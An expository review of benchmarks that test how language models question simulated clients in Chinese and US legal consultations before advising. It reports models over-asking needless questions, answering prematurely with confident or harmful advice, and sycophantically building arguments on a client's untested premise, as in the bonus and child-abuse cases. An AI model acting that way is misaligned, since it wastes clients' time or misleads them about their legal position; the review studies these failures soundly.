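GPT-4o-mini rated 97.0% of the replies from LeCoDe's simulated client relevant and 99.3% consistent with the facts, while the legal expert accepted 88%. The criteria differed, and with only 50 replies the expert's figure could plausibly lie between about 76% and 94%. Even so, a high mark from another model is weak evidence that a lawyer would be satisfied.

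DLawBench's simulator has a harder task, because it must play each client in a cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial style. Annotators who read excerpts without being told the style identified it correctly in 96.9% of them. This shows that the simulator can keep up a role, but not that real withdrawn clients talk that way, because annotators would recognise a caricature even more easily.

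Researchers can also look for simulator errors while a test is running. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025) did this in simulations of people searching medical records, described in *From Conversation to Query Execution*. A second model checks each finished conversation, and if the simulated user broke its rules, the conversation runs again whether or not the tested model succeeded. This method would also suit legal tests, but it only catches departures from the script, not an unrealistic script.

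### Does the judge agree with experts?

Experts checked 100 of the LexPilot judge's decisions on each of three tasks. The judge agreed with them 93% of the time on whether a reply asked a question or predicted a verdict, 89% on whether a question was useful, and 96% on which verdict the model had predicted. The average of 92.7% includes the last task, in which the judge mostly reads off an answer. Judging whether a question was useful is the task closest to counting over-questioning, and it was also the hardest for the experts, who agreed with each other 92% of the time.

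In DLawBench, legal experts and a panel of up to three model judges agreed on 95.5% of 422 rubric items, which are single yes-or-no criteria such as whether the model asked a particular question. Judges made by the same company as the tested model stood aside. This agreement looks better than the 93% for LexPilot's judge, but some agreement comes from chance, especially when most items have the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

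kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Corrected for chance, LexPilot's 93% agreement becomes 0.86 and DLawBench's 95.5% becomes 0.848. The corrected scores are practically equal because chance alone would produce about 50% agreement for LexPilot and about 70% for DLawBench.

Even a good judge can distort the measured rate of a rare failure. Suppose it misses 7% of premature answers and wrongly flags 7% of the other replies. If a model answers prematurely in 10% of consultations, the measured rate will be 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.07 = 15.6%, more than one and a half times the true rate. A true rate of 40% would be measured as 41.4%. Such a judge makes careful models look worse than they are and understates their advantage over careless ones. Researchers can correct for this if they publish the judge's error rate in each direction, which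 can't be worked out from a single agreement figure.

The wording of the criteria may also matter. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines this in Korean support dialogues, where the judge checks, for example, whether a counsellor who gives legal information also tells the client to confirm it with a professional. One version of the rule begins with an "if" clause, and another states the same condition as an exception at the end. It is worth testing a criterion such as "the model asked an unnecessary question" in at least two wordings on the same conversations.

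### Do real clients behave like the simulator?

None of these checks compares the simulator with a real client. The best comparison comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks with 31 simulators that dealt with the same AI agent. The study scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, results and ratings of the agent matched those of people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

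The people in this study were acting out a task from written instructions, and someone who faces eviction may differ from a simulator even more. But the finding about early information may not carry over to law, because legal simulators are instructed to hold back. Yuan and colleagues tell theirs to reply as briefly as possible and not to disclose too much. In their transcripts of real consultations, clients talk about as much as the lawyers or slightly more, and annotators needed a category for key information that clients add without being asked. A simulated client may therefore be harder to interview than a real one because it volunteers less, but easier because it answers almost every clear question promptly and truthfully. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

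LexPilot tested models with two less ideal clients, one who is vague at first and one who gives a wrong or incomplete answer and then corrects it. Prediction quality fell modestly for all three models. But each client did this only once per conversation, and neither ever lost patience. The standard instructions for the clients in LeCoDe and LexPilot don't tell them to leave after too many questions, so over-questioning hurts a model's results less in these tests than it might in practice. DLawBench notes that real clients can also change style partway through, for instance by becoming withdrawn when a sensitive subject comes up.

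*SimulatorArena* (2025) examines whether simulators can reliably stand in for people in tests of AI assistants, and concludes that they are an effective, low-cost substitute. This is compatible with the less favourable customer-service results, because a simulator could rank assistants correctly while getting their success rates wrong. A correct ranking may be enough for a developer who wants to know which of two fine-tuned models asks better questions, provided that the simulated client's unrealistic patience doesn't help one model more than the other. Estimating how many real tenants would get premature advice requires accurate rates. A test that scores only the model's first reply avoids the problem, since no client has to answer.

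## Experiments that control which facts are missing

Scoring a first reply is most informative when the researcher knows exactly what the client has left out. Zhang and colleagues knew this for LexPilot because they wrote paired consultations, one complete and one without the decisive facts.

### One case, two consultations

The team took first-instance civil judgments from China's public database and chose 12 for each of 36 common types of dispute, such as divorces and unpaid loans. They kept only judgments that name the points on which the parties disagree. For each point, a language model extracted the relevant facts, called the case's key facts, and a legal expert checked the extraction.

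The language model then wrote two conversations between the client and a lawyer, one with the key facts and one without them. Both have the same number of turns, so a tested model can't identify the incomplete one by counting turns. The experts added anything missing from the complete version and deleted any trace of the key facts from the incomplete one. They also used the court's reasoning to check that the incomplete version no longer allowed a definite conclusion.

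Each incomplete version in LexPilot omits only facts tied to the disputed point, whereas a real client may also get dates wrong or dwell on a legally irrelevant grievance.

### Replies without an instruction to ask

LexPilot's pilot study shows how models reply without being told to look for missing facts. Zhang and colleagues used 259 consultations that students had written from memory, each lacking at least one key fact. GPT-5.4 predicted the verdict outright in 41.3% of them, Kimi K2.5 in 36.3% and GLM-5 in 34.4%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 told the client that the information was inadequate in only 7.3% of cases, GLM-5 in 5.8% and Kimi K2.5 in 4.2%.

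In one case, a neighbour's sheep had eaten the client's crops and the client had taken a sheep in return. The police mediated and both sides signed a document. Days later, the neighbour carried off 500 bundles of the client's cornstalks. The client didn't mention the document's terms, which may have entitled the neighbour to the cornstalks. Kimi K2.5 replied that the client could "absolutely sue" for the full loss.

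The remaining replies gave general advice. Between 27.4% and 34.7% of each model's replies discussed how the missing fact might change the outcome, and between 19.7% and 32.0% ignored it. Discussing the missing fact can be useful. For example, when an unpaid worker didn't know whether the boss or a foreman was legally the employer, Gemini 3.1 Pro explained who would owe the wages in each case and recommended suing both, which protects the worker either way.

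These rates depend partly on the setting. The question in the students' consultations was whether a court would support the client's claims, which invites a verdict. A model judge sorted the replies into four categories. The expert checks described earlier covered the judge's decisions in the main test but not this sorting, which can be difficult. For example, one client fell ill after a group tour and didn't say whether the tour's meals were to blame. The model being tested advised looking for proof that other travellers had also fallen ill. Zhang and colleagues present this reply as ignoring the missing fact, though such proof would help to establish it.

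### Replies with an instruction to ask when needed

In the main test, the prompt tells the model to compare the client's facts with the legal elements of the dispute. If the facts support a chain of legal reasoning, the model must predict the verdict on each claim. If a missing element blocks the reasoning, the model must name one key point, explain why it matters and ask one question about it.

With this prompt, Claude Opus 5 wrongly treated 16.4% of the underspecified consultations as complete (answering prematurely) and 38.7% of the complete ones as incomplete (over-asking). The other seven general-purpose models that Zhang and colleagues tested also over-asked more often than they answered prematurely. The last two columns of the table show what these rates would mean for 1,000 clients if 80% left out a key fact.

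| Model | Premature rate | Over-asking rate | Premature answers per 1,000 clients | Over-asked clients per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.4% | 38.7% | 132 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.0% | 39.1% | 152 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.4% | 38.4% | 163 | 77 |
| GLM-5.3 | 22.0% | 47.0% | 176 | 94 |
| Kimi K3 | 26.9% | 44.7% | 215 | 89 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 27.8% | 51.9% | 222 | 104 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 28.0% | 44.9% | 224 | 90 |
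| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.2% | 47.2% | 233 | 94 |

Half the consultations in the test omit a key fact. At that share, Claude Opus 5 would give 82 premature answers per 1,000 clients and over-ask 193, so over-asking looks like its main problem. Premature answers become the more common error when more than about 70% of clients omit a key fact. The true share is uncertain. It was 44% in LexPilot's own study of lay writers, which a later section discusses.

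The share of incomplete consultations also affects how far a client can trust a verdict. When half are incomplete, about 21% of the verdicts that Claude Opus 5 gives in its first reply are premature. This rises to 52% when 80% of consultations are incomplete, because fewer clients have told the model enough to justify a verdict.

Over-asking may also be the less harmful mistake. In the first tenant example, the expected loss was 30 for advising at once and 11 for asking, so a premature answer added 19, while a needless question added 5. With those invented losses, premature answers do more total harm than over-asking even when only half the consultations are incomplete, since 82 premature answers add 1,558 (82 × 19) and 193 needless questions add 965 (193 × 5).

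The two tests don't show that the prompt stopped premature answering or caused over-asking, because they differed in other ways. They used different models, for example GPT-5.4 in the pilot and GPT-5.6 Sol in the main test. The pilot used students' messages, whereas the main test used generated conversations averaging about six turns. The pilot also contained no complete consultations, so it couldn't have revealed over-asking. Its models could give conditional advice, an option missing from the later prompt. To measure the prompt's effect, researchers would have to run the same models on the same consultations with and without it.

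The judge's mistakes also affect the measured rates. If the judge misclassified 7% of replies in each direction, which would fit its 93% agreement with experts, Claude Opus 5's true premature rate would be about 11% and its true over-asking rate about 37%.

A model that notices facts are missing must still ask about the right ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately by requiring models to ask a question in every underspecified consultation. Claude Opus 5 asked at least one useful question within two rounds in 74.2% of these consultations, GPT-5.6 Sol in 73.4% and MiniMax-M3, the weakest general-purpose model, in 61.1%. On average, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did best when the dispute was about who was liable or who owned something, and worst when it was about an amount of money. An amount often depends on many small payments, so it may be harder to see which one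 the client has left out.

### When several facts are missing

If a client leaves out several key facts, a model that asks one good question can still stop too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with problems where the researchers can prove when the model has enough information. The problems cover mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medicine and a guessing game, but not law.

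In the logic puzzles, the model receives some facts about a person and rules such as "if Alice is plain and proud, she is smart". It must work out whether a further statement about her is true, and may ask about one attribute per turn, for up to ten turns. A puzzle's difficulty is k, the smallest number of further facts that is certain to settle the answer. A program checks whether the facts the model has obtained leave only one possible answer. Huang and colleagues call this final sufficiency, and it doesn't depend on the answer the model gives.

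The table shows how five models, all now old, behaved when k was 3.

| Model | Never had enough facts | Kept asking after it had enough | Stopped on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 81.5% | 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 9.7% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.5% | 27.0% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 29.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.5% | 23.3% | 4.2% |

None of the five models stopped asking questions at the right time in more than 14% of puzzles. The Gemini models usually asked too few questions. GPT-5 usually asked too many, but only slightly, since it averaged 4.7. When only one fact was missing, GPT-5 always obtained enough information, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 92.3% of puzzles.

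The models that stopped early did so even though the prompt said that the initial facts were insufficient and required them to ask questions before answering. Removing this warning lowered final sufficiency. However, the simulated source of information was designed to give truthful replies that revealed as little as possible. Models did better with a cooperative source, and many real clients would be more forthcoming than the simulated one.

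How often a model stopped asking questions too early also varied with the subject. In one of the gene-regulation tasks, again with three facts missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained enough information 95.5% of the time and GPT-5 only 60%, although GPT-5 had done better in the logic puzzles. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that asks enough questions in a logic puzzle will ask enough about an eviction.

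Huang and colleagues traced part of the problem to models underestimating how many facts were missing. When asked for the number, models answered "none" in only 0.6% of incomplete puzzles. GPT-5 gave the right number in 93.5% of puzzles with one missing fact, but in only 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. In LexPilot, by contrast, models often failed to detect that anything was missing. One likely reason is that a puzzle lists every rule, whereas a legal adviser has to know which facts are legally decisive.

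In some of their experiments, Huang and colleagues tried to keep models from answering too early by rejecting any answer given before the model had asked k questions. This rule sets a minimum number of questions but doesn't ensure that they are useful. When the researchers told GPT-5 that exactly three facts were missing and asked it to name all three in advance, it chose the right set only 16.5% of the time. It did far better when it could ask one question at a time and use each answer to choose the next. Outside a puzzle, nobody knows in advance how many facts are missing, so a minimum of three questions would make a tenant with one missing fact answer two unnecessary questions.

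A poor first question did little harm if the next one was useful. In puzzles with two or three missing facts, Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question was useful with those in which the first was not but the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough facts differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups.

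These experiments also show why a correct answer is weak evidence that the model asked enough. With three facts missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro had enough facts in 38% of puzzles but answered 69.8% correctly. Guessing explains nearly all of the difference, because each answer is either yes or no, so guessing on the other 62% of puzzles would get about half of them right, or 31% of the total.

### Whether questions improve the verdict

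Court verdicts have three categories instead of two, but a lucky guess is possible there as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore score predictions with the weighted kappa described earlier, which gives no credit for chance agreement. They compared five conditions on the same 432 cases, which contain 657 separate claims:

| Model | Off-target questions | No questions | Free questioning | Targeted questions | Complete consultation |
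|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.386 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.373 | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.303 | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.592 |

In the "no questions" condition, the model had to predict the verdict from the underspecified consultation. In the free questioning condition, it could first ask the simulated client up to three questions. Asking questions closed 40% of the gap between no questions and the complete consultation for Claude Opus 5, 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four of the other five general-purpose models also improved. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, scored slightly lower, but the drop was smaller than the typical variation between its runs.

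For the targeted and off-target conditions, Zhang and colleagues showed each model the key facts and had it write questions that would either elicit or avoid them. A second model checked that the questions had worked as intended. The tested model then started afresh and predicted the verdict from the conversation alone. Targeted questions recovered between 53% and 59% of the gap, so the models would do better if they asked better questions.

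All three models made worse predictions with off-target questions than with no questions. The proof discussed earlier, that information can't hurt on average, assumes that an adviser can ignore the answer. These models evidently didn't ignore the irrelevant answers. They may have given them too much weight, or they may have treated a client's repeated "I don't know" as a lack of evidence. The length of the conversation could also matter, since the "no questions" condition was three rounds shorter. A control with three rounds of small talk would help separate these explanations.

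The experiment used deliberately off-target questions, so it doesn't show how often models harm their own predictions by asking such questions. It does suggest that unnecessary questions, such as asking the tenant for her landlord's first name or the colour of the front door, may worsen the advice as well as waste the client's time.

### Facts that arrive in pieces

Even with targeted questions, the models scored between 0.089 and 0.104 lower than they did on complete consultations, although the conversations now contained every fact the researchers had removed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that how the information is presented may partly explain the gap.

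An earlier experiment outside law found a much larger effect of this kind. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into small pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, all now old, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1 scored 91.7% on the arithmetic problems when given them whole and 70.7% when given them in pieces.

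Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list, so the new wording was not the main cause of the drop. Results also became much less consistent. For the same instruction, the gap between a model's best and worst conversations more than doubled.

Laban and colleagues name early answers as one cause of the drop. Models proposed full solutions before they had the necessary facts and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied on these attempts even after the user had supplied the real facts, so a premature answer can do harm even after the missing fact arrives. For example, a model that has told the tenant her notice is defective may stick to that answer after she mentions moving in eight months ago. But the main experiment varied how the facts arrived, not when the model first answered, so it can't show how much of the 39% drop is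 due to early answers.

The simulated users in that study revealed further facts whether or not the model asked for them, so an early answer didn't end the conversation. But a legal client who gets a confident answer may leave before revealing the remaining facts.

Repeating the facts helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% when it received the whole instruction at once and 59.1% when it received it in pieces. It reached 65.3% when every message repeated all the earlier ones, and 76.6% when the user restated everything at the end. Laban and colleagues point out that restating everything at the end is unrealistic, since a system can't know in advance which message will be the last. But a legal adviser can do something similar by summarising the client's facts just before advising, as lawyers' interview guides recommend.

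Later results suggest that newer models can handle facts that come in pieces when the task is simple. In Huang and colleagues' logic puzzles with three missing facts, gpt-oss-120B obtained enough facts 90.3% of the time and answered correctly 95.3% of the time. If it always answered correctly when it had enough facts, and guessed with a 50% chance of being right when it didn't, its accuracy would be 95.2%. Assuming it did guess at that rate, it must have used the facts correctly in nearly every conversation where it had enough, and its errors came mostly from not obtaining enough facts.

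The medical tasks in the same study were harder. In these tasks, the model had to find the right diagnosis or treatment without seeing the guideline that determined it, which is closer to a legal consultation. With four facts missing and no irrelevant questions to choose from, GPT-5 obtained 80.7% of the necessary facts on average and reached the right recommendation in 69.6% of cases. Recommendations were more accurate in conversations that followed the guideline's order, even among those where the model obtained every necessary fact. Early findings in a guideline determine which later ones matter, and legal rules often have the same structure. For example, how long a tenant has lived in a home determines whether her co-tenants matter.

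LexPilot's tests suggest that models still have difficulty when a client is vague at first or corrects a mistake. The drops in score are small, but they are large relative to the gain from asking questions. Free questioning raised Claude Opus 5's score by 0.087, but the gain was 0.047 with the vague client and 0.019 with the client who corrected a mistake. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain fell from 0.051 to 0.019 and 0.007, respectively.

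Surprisingly, the correction did more harm than the vagueness, even though the client volunteered it in the next turn, whereas the vague client revealed the fact only if the model followed up. The models may have kept using the first version of the fact, as those in the 2025 study kept their first answers. The three-round limit could also be responsible, because a model that asked its first relevant question in the last round based its prediction on a false fact that the client had no chance to correct.

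### What a court verdict can show

A court verdict is a useful standard because neither the tested model nor the annotators decided it. If a model's predictions move closer to the verdicts across hundreds of claims when it obtains a fact, that fact probably mattered. Verdicts are therefore well suited to comparing conditions on the same cases, as Zhang and colleagues do.

Court rulings are less suitable for judging a single piece of advice, because the court heard both sides and examined the evidence, while the adviser hears only the client. In LexPilot, the simulated client's facts come from the court's own findings, so the client already knows what the court will accept as true. A real tenant may say that she moved in three years ago but be unable to prove it. Even with the complete consultation, the best model scored only 0.646, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean that the model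 missed something an adviser could have found out.

The scoring also leaves out much of what makes advice good. A model that tells a client "you'll probably win, but it's close" gets the same credit as one that promises victory. The verdict "partially supported" covers both a client who wins almost everything and one who wins almost nothing. Since each of the three verdicts accounts for about a third of the claims, a model can often pick the right verdict for the wrong reason.

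All these cases also went to judgment, so a test built from them leaves out people with similar problems who settled, gave up or never sued, perhaps on good advice. Advice can change the verdict too. If an adviser tells the tenant to look for her old lease, and the lease proves when she moved in, she may win a case she would otherwise have lost. Comparing the model's advice with the verdict would show whether the model predicted that she could stay, but not whether it told her to look for the lease or to answer the court papers in time.

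## Simulated consultations from first message to advice

LexPilot lets a model ask up to three questions before it must predict a verdict. A full simulated consultation runs longer and ends with advice. The model starts with only the client's opening message, and in each round it either asks a question or gives its advice.

In one case from DLawBench, by Zhang and colleagues, the client is a worker who was injured in a factory, signed a compensation agreement and now suspects that the payment was far too low. The model can send up to ten messages before it must submit a legal memo. If it asks the right questions, it learns that the worker signed for RMB 4,000 on the day of leaving hospital, before anyone had assessed the disability. It also learns that the factory had applied for official recognition of the injury one day earlier, which the worker didn't know when signing. An appeal court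 revoked the agreement because these facts made it grossly unfair.

The worker instead believes the agreement is invalid because the factory applied pressure. Olmo-3-32B-Think, a fairly small open model, had some of the facts but wrongly based its memo on this theory. It also misstated the payment as RMB 40,000 and missed the sequence of dates.

### How many of the facts come out

Yuan and colleagues took LeCoDe's 3,696 consultations from Chinese short-video platforms, where licensed lawyers advise people live in front of an audience. The consultations average about 30 turns, or 15 exchanges, and annotators with legal training listed about nine key facts in each. People who describe their case in public may differ from those who write privately to a chat model. The mix of cases is also unusual for everyday advice, since rape, homicide and fraud are among the dataset's most common criminal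 matters.

The team tested models on 740 of these cases, with at most ten questions each. All the models in the table are now old. The advice score is a model judge's overall rating out of 100.

| Model | Listed facts obtained | Obtained in the first five rounds | Average rounds | Advice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 39.8% | 31.2% | 10.0 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4 | 35.9% | 34.4% | 4.9 | 58.1 |
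| GPT-4o mini | 33.0% | 25.9% | 10.0 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.0% | 25.1% | 7.5 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 25.1% | 6.3 | 62.2 |

Qwen-max obtained the most facts of any model that Yuan and colleagues hadn't trained themselves, but it still missed six in ten. When a case had more facts, models asked slightly more questions but obtained a smaller share of the facts.

These percentages probably understate what the models could have learned from a real client. The annotators compiled each list from what came out in the original conversation, so the human lawyer scores 100% by definition. If a model asks a sensible question that the lawyer never asked, the simulated client answers "I don't know" and the model gets no credit. The models also had ten exchanges, compared with about 15 for the lawyers.

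Weighting each fact by its importance raises the models' recall only slightly, from 35.9% to 37.2% for GPT-4 and from 39.8% to 41.3% for Qwen-max. The increase would be clearly larger if the models had concentrated on the important facts. They missed facts that directly affect the outcome nearly as often as they missed opinions and procedural details, and a different list wouldn't explain why they missed so many of the important ones.

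In LeCoDe, GPT-4 typically started advising after five questions, when almost two-thirds of the listed facts were still unknown. Many of its answers were therefore probably premature, but LeCoDe can't show how many because it didn't check whether the advice was conditional on the missing facts.

### Covering a fact and finding it out

DLawBench contains 264 Chinese and 197 US cases, which 25 legal experts prepared from published court opinions. Each case has about 12 facts, and each fact has two versions. The simulated client knows only the client's version, which is in everyday language and includes the client's mistakes. The other version follows the court's findings, and only the judges see it. In an average case, the two versions conflict on about 69% of the facts. Where they conflict, the court rejected or corrected the client's belief, or declined to credit it. The experts also checked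 that an interviewer could detect each mistake from other facts the client knows.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, scoring 83.7% on Fact Coverage, 57.6% on Inquiry (asking the experts' questions), and 56.2% on legal reasoning. OpenAI has since released newer models, such as the GPT-5.6 Sol in LexPilot's tests.

GPT-5.5's Fact Coverage score in LeCoDe is more than twice GPT-4's, but this does not show that it found out more than twice as much. Zhang and colleagues describe Fact Coverage in one place as the share of facts the model collects and in another as the share it mentions in its memo, and their formula uses the memo. A fact counts as covered if the memo discusses the topic, in either the client's version or the court's, and the judges are instructed to count even an inaccurate discussion. A model can therefore cover a fact by guessing it or by repeating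 a client's mistake.

Inquiry is a better measure of how well a model asks for key facts, but it also has flaws. One of the US cases concerns police officers who failed to enforce a restraining order. Its six Inquiry items include subpoenaing phone records and deposing the officers, which a lawyer would do long after a first interview, if at all. GPT-5.5 scored 63.5% on Inquiry in the Chinese cases and 51.8% in the US ones, and items like these may explain some of the difference. The US cases also come from federal courts, most often the Supreme Court, so few of them resemble the problems people usually take to a legal aid office.

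The differences between models are still informative because they all faced the same items. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored between 53.7% and 57.6%, and no other model scored above 43%. Claude Opus 4.7 covered 73.0% of the facts in its memos but asked only 35.5% of the expert questions. The difference between it and GPT-5.5 is much smaller when only the memos are compared.

### Does a better interview go with better advice?

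In LeCoDe, how much a model found out was only weakly related to its advice score. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score but obtained fewer facts than most of the other models. Across the twelve general-purpose models, the correlation between recall and the advice score is about 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In DLawBench, by contrast, the correlation between information gathering and legal reasoning is 0.94.

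The scoring can explain much of this contrast. LeCoDe's judge rates qualities such as professionalism, fluency and safety, and a well-written general answer can score well on these even if it doesn't fit the client's case. In DLawBench, the two scores overlap because a model gets credit for reasoning correctly about a fact only if its memo covers that fact, and coverage makes up half of the information-gathering score. The 26 models also range from very weak to strong, and a strong model will tend to be better at both tasks even if doing one well doesn't help with the other.

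Neither correlation therefore shows how much a client gains from a better interview. LexPilot's experiment is better evidence because it compared the same models on the same cases with different questions, and targeted questions improved the models' predictions.

### Clients who are hard to interview

Zhang and colleagues ran every case with four kinds of client, changing only how the client talked about the facts.

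- The cooperative client is calm and organised, and provides whatever the lawyer needs.
- The dependent client is anxious and goes off on tangents, and doesn't drive the conversation but will answer whatever the lawyer asks.
- The withdrawn client distrusts the lawyer, gives minimal answers and dodges sensitive questions, opening up only after coming to feel safe.
- The adversarial client is blunt, interrupts, and pushes back when the lawyer questions their account.

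Models gathered less information and reasoned less well about the law with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. Their performance fell much less with adversarial clients, perhaps because people who insist on their own view of the case reveal a good deal while doing so.

Zhang and colleagues call it a paradox that models do worst with the clients who most need guidance. For withdrawn clients, part of the drop comes from the test itself. If the simulator is instructed to dodge direct questions, even an excellent lawyer would learn less in ten turns. Measuring how much of the drop is due to the models would require lawyers to interview the same simulated clients, and Zhang and colleagues don't report such a comparison. The result for dependent clients is more worrying, since these clients answer the lawyer's questions. A model that could identify the facts it needed and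 steer the client back to them should do nearly as well with them as with other clients.

How a model handles missing facts matters as much as how many are missing. In one Chinese case, a withdrawn client complained about an online post that reported suspected abuse of a child. The outcome depended on whether the child's face was masked in the photograph, whether the post contained identifying details, and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. The client avoided these subjects. Kimi K2.6 asked about screenshots, links and the owner of the account, but didn't press the client on the facts that would decide the case. Its memo then described the photograph as showing the child's face, treated the abuse report as fabricated, and recommended claiming damages.

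This memo gives advice prematurely, and the advice is harmful because it could lead the client to sue over a report that the law may protect. The model satisfied only 28.6% of the Inquiry items, but its Fact Coverage was 81.8% because the memo discussed most of the right topics. It scored zero on both parts of legal reasoning. DLawBench allows the model to give conditional advice in its memo, so it doesn't force premature answers.

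### Accepting the client's theory

A model can also ask many questions and still go wrong if they all assume the client's view of the case is right. Suppose the tenant with the 60-day notice believes she is safe from eviction because she has never missed the rent. A model that accepts this may ask for her bank statements and receipts but never ask when she moved in.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar result in a dispute over a bonus. The client, in the dependent style, complained that the employer had paid an accountant's bonus instead of a deputy finance manager's. The model asked about the employment contract, the performance rules, the change of job and the salary records. Its memo covered 95% of the facts, and the conversation or the case file supported everything in it. But the memo handled only 10% of the facts correctly and addressed none of the legal issues the experts had listed.

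The model treated the case as one of unpaid wages and an unauthorised change of position. It first needed to establish whether the employer owed the bonus. This depended on whether a contract or policy promised it, whether the job title determined the amount, and whether a figure on the pay slip was a commitment or just an accounting entry. A related company had also taken over as employer at some point, so the client might have been claiming against the wrong company. Much of the model's memo covered time limits and preserving evidence, which would help only if the client had a right to the money.

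Zhang and colleagues treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. In law it can be hard to notice, because the model builds a competent argument on an untested premise without flattering the client or endorsing an obvious falsehood, and the client has every reason to be pleased with the argument.

The two cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is, but the scores allow a rough estimate. About 31% of the facts are undisputed, so a model that covered every fact and always repeated the client's version would get about 31% of them right. GPT-5.5 got 58.3% right, or about 70% of those it covered. If it covered undisputed facts as often as the others and made no mistakes on them, it corrected or properly qualified about 56% of the client's mistaken beliefs that came up in its memos. The other 44% would include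 ordinary errors, like the misstated RMB 40,000, as well as cases where it accepted the client's view.

Real clients may be right more often than the simulated ones, because the annotators chose clients whose position the court had at least partly rejected. A model that treated every client as unreliable would have an advantage here that it wouldn't have in practice, where it might put off a tenant whose account is accurate. The undisputed facts partly guard against this, because a model loses credit if it gets them wrong.

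### When the interview ends

Five of the twelve general-purpose models in LeCoDe averaged ten rounds, the maximum allowed, so they almost never ended the questioning on their own. Qwen-max and GPT-4o mini were among them, so their scores are for advice that the test forced them to give. GPT-4 did stop on its own, and it had gathered more information after five questions than Qwen-max had.

Most of the listed facts were still missing when the five models reached the limit, so they had good reason to keep asking questions. But their questions weren't finding the facts. Multiplying Qwen-max's recall by the average of nine facts per case gives about 3.6 facts in ten rounds. Even if no round produced more than one of them, at least six rounds in ten produced nothing new from the list. By the same calculation, at least a third of GPT-4's rounds produced nothing new.

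Zhang and colleagues don't report comparable figures for DLawBench on how many turns the models used or how often they submitted a memo early. In both the bonus and child-abuse consultations, the model stopped after eight of the ten allowed turns, when it could still have asked about the decisive points.

*Ready Jurist One* gives the clearest view of interviews that end too soon or not at all. Its environments, called J1-ENVS, include a consultation task in which a simulated member of the public asks the questions and the scores measure only the model's answers. Two drafting tasks come closer to measuring the model's questioning. In one, the model interviews a plaintiff, decides when to stop, and writes the complaint that starts a lawsuit. *Ready Jurist One* then scores how well the complaint's content matches the original case. The models it tested are also old.

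| Model | Average rounds (limit 20) | Content score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| InternLM3 8B | 2.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 89.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.8 | 89.2 |
| LawLLM 13B | 20.0 | 2.9 |

Ministral ended the interview almost at once, while LawLLM, which has had extra legal training, continued to the limit every time. The court complaints they drafted were equally useless. Ministral's still scored 60 for layout, so a client might have received what looked like a proper court document but contained hardly any of the right facts. Both models are weak, and they may have failed to follow the format of the exercise rather than misjudged when to stop.

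Among the models that could do the task, the number of rounds is a poor indicator of quality. GPT-4o needed about half as many rounds as Claude 3.7 to reach the same result, and InternLM3 got most of the content right in fewer than three.

GPT-4o's 89.9 is also far better than any result in LeCoDe. Differences in the simulated clients and the scoring could be responsible, but the drafting task should also make questioning much easier, because the model receives a template listing the parties, claims, facts and legal grounds, and evidence that a complaint must contain. The model can use the template to decide what to ask and check when it has finished. By contrast, an adviser who hears about a 60-day notice has to work out from the law that they need to ask for the move-in date.

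### What an unnecessary question costs the model

None of these three tests counts unnecessary questions. An unnecessary question lowers the score only if the model then runs out of rounds before asking a more useful one. A model that has everything it needs after four questions can ask six more without lowering its recall or the rating of its advice.

Yuan and colleagues treat a lower average number of rounds as more efficient, but a model can also get a low average by stopping too early, as ChatLaw did. They instruct the model not to repeat itself, but none of their scores measures repetition.

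DLawBench is worse in this respect, because it rewards asking questions and doesn't limit how many a model can ask in one message. In an inheritance case, the experts specified 15 lines of inquiry, one of which covers the dates, places, bank accounts, witnesses and receipts for two cash payments. A model with ten messages can cover the whole list only by asking many questions at once. The simulated client answers in two or three short sentences, so many of the questions would go unanswered, but the model still gets credit for asking them. Only the adversarial client has instructions to object to nitpicking.

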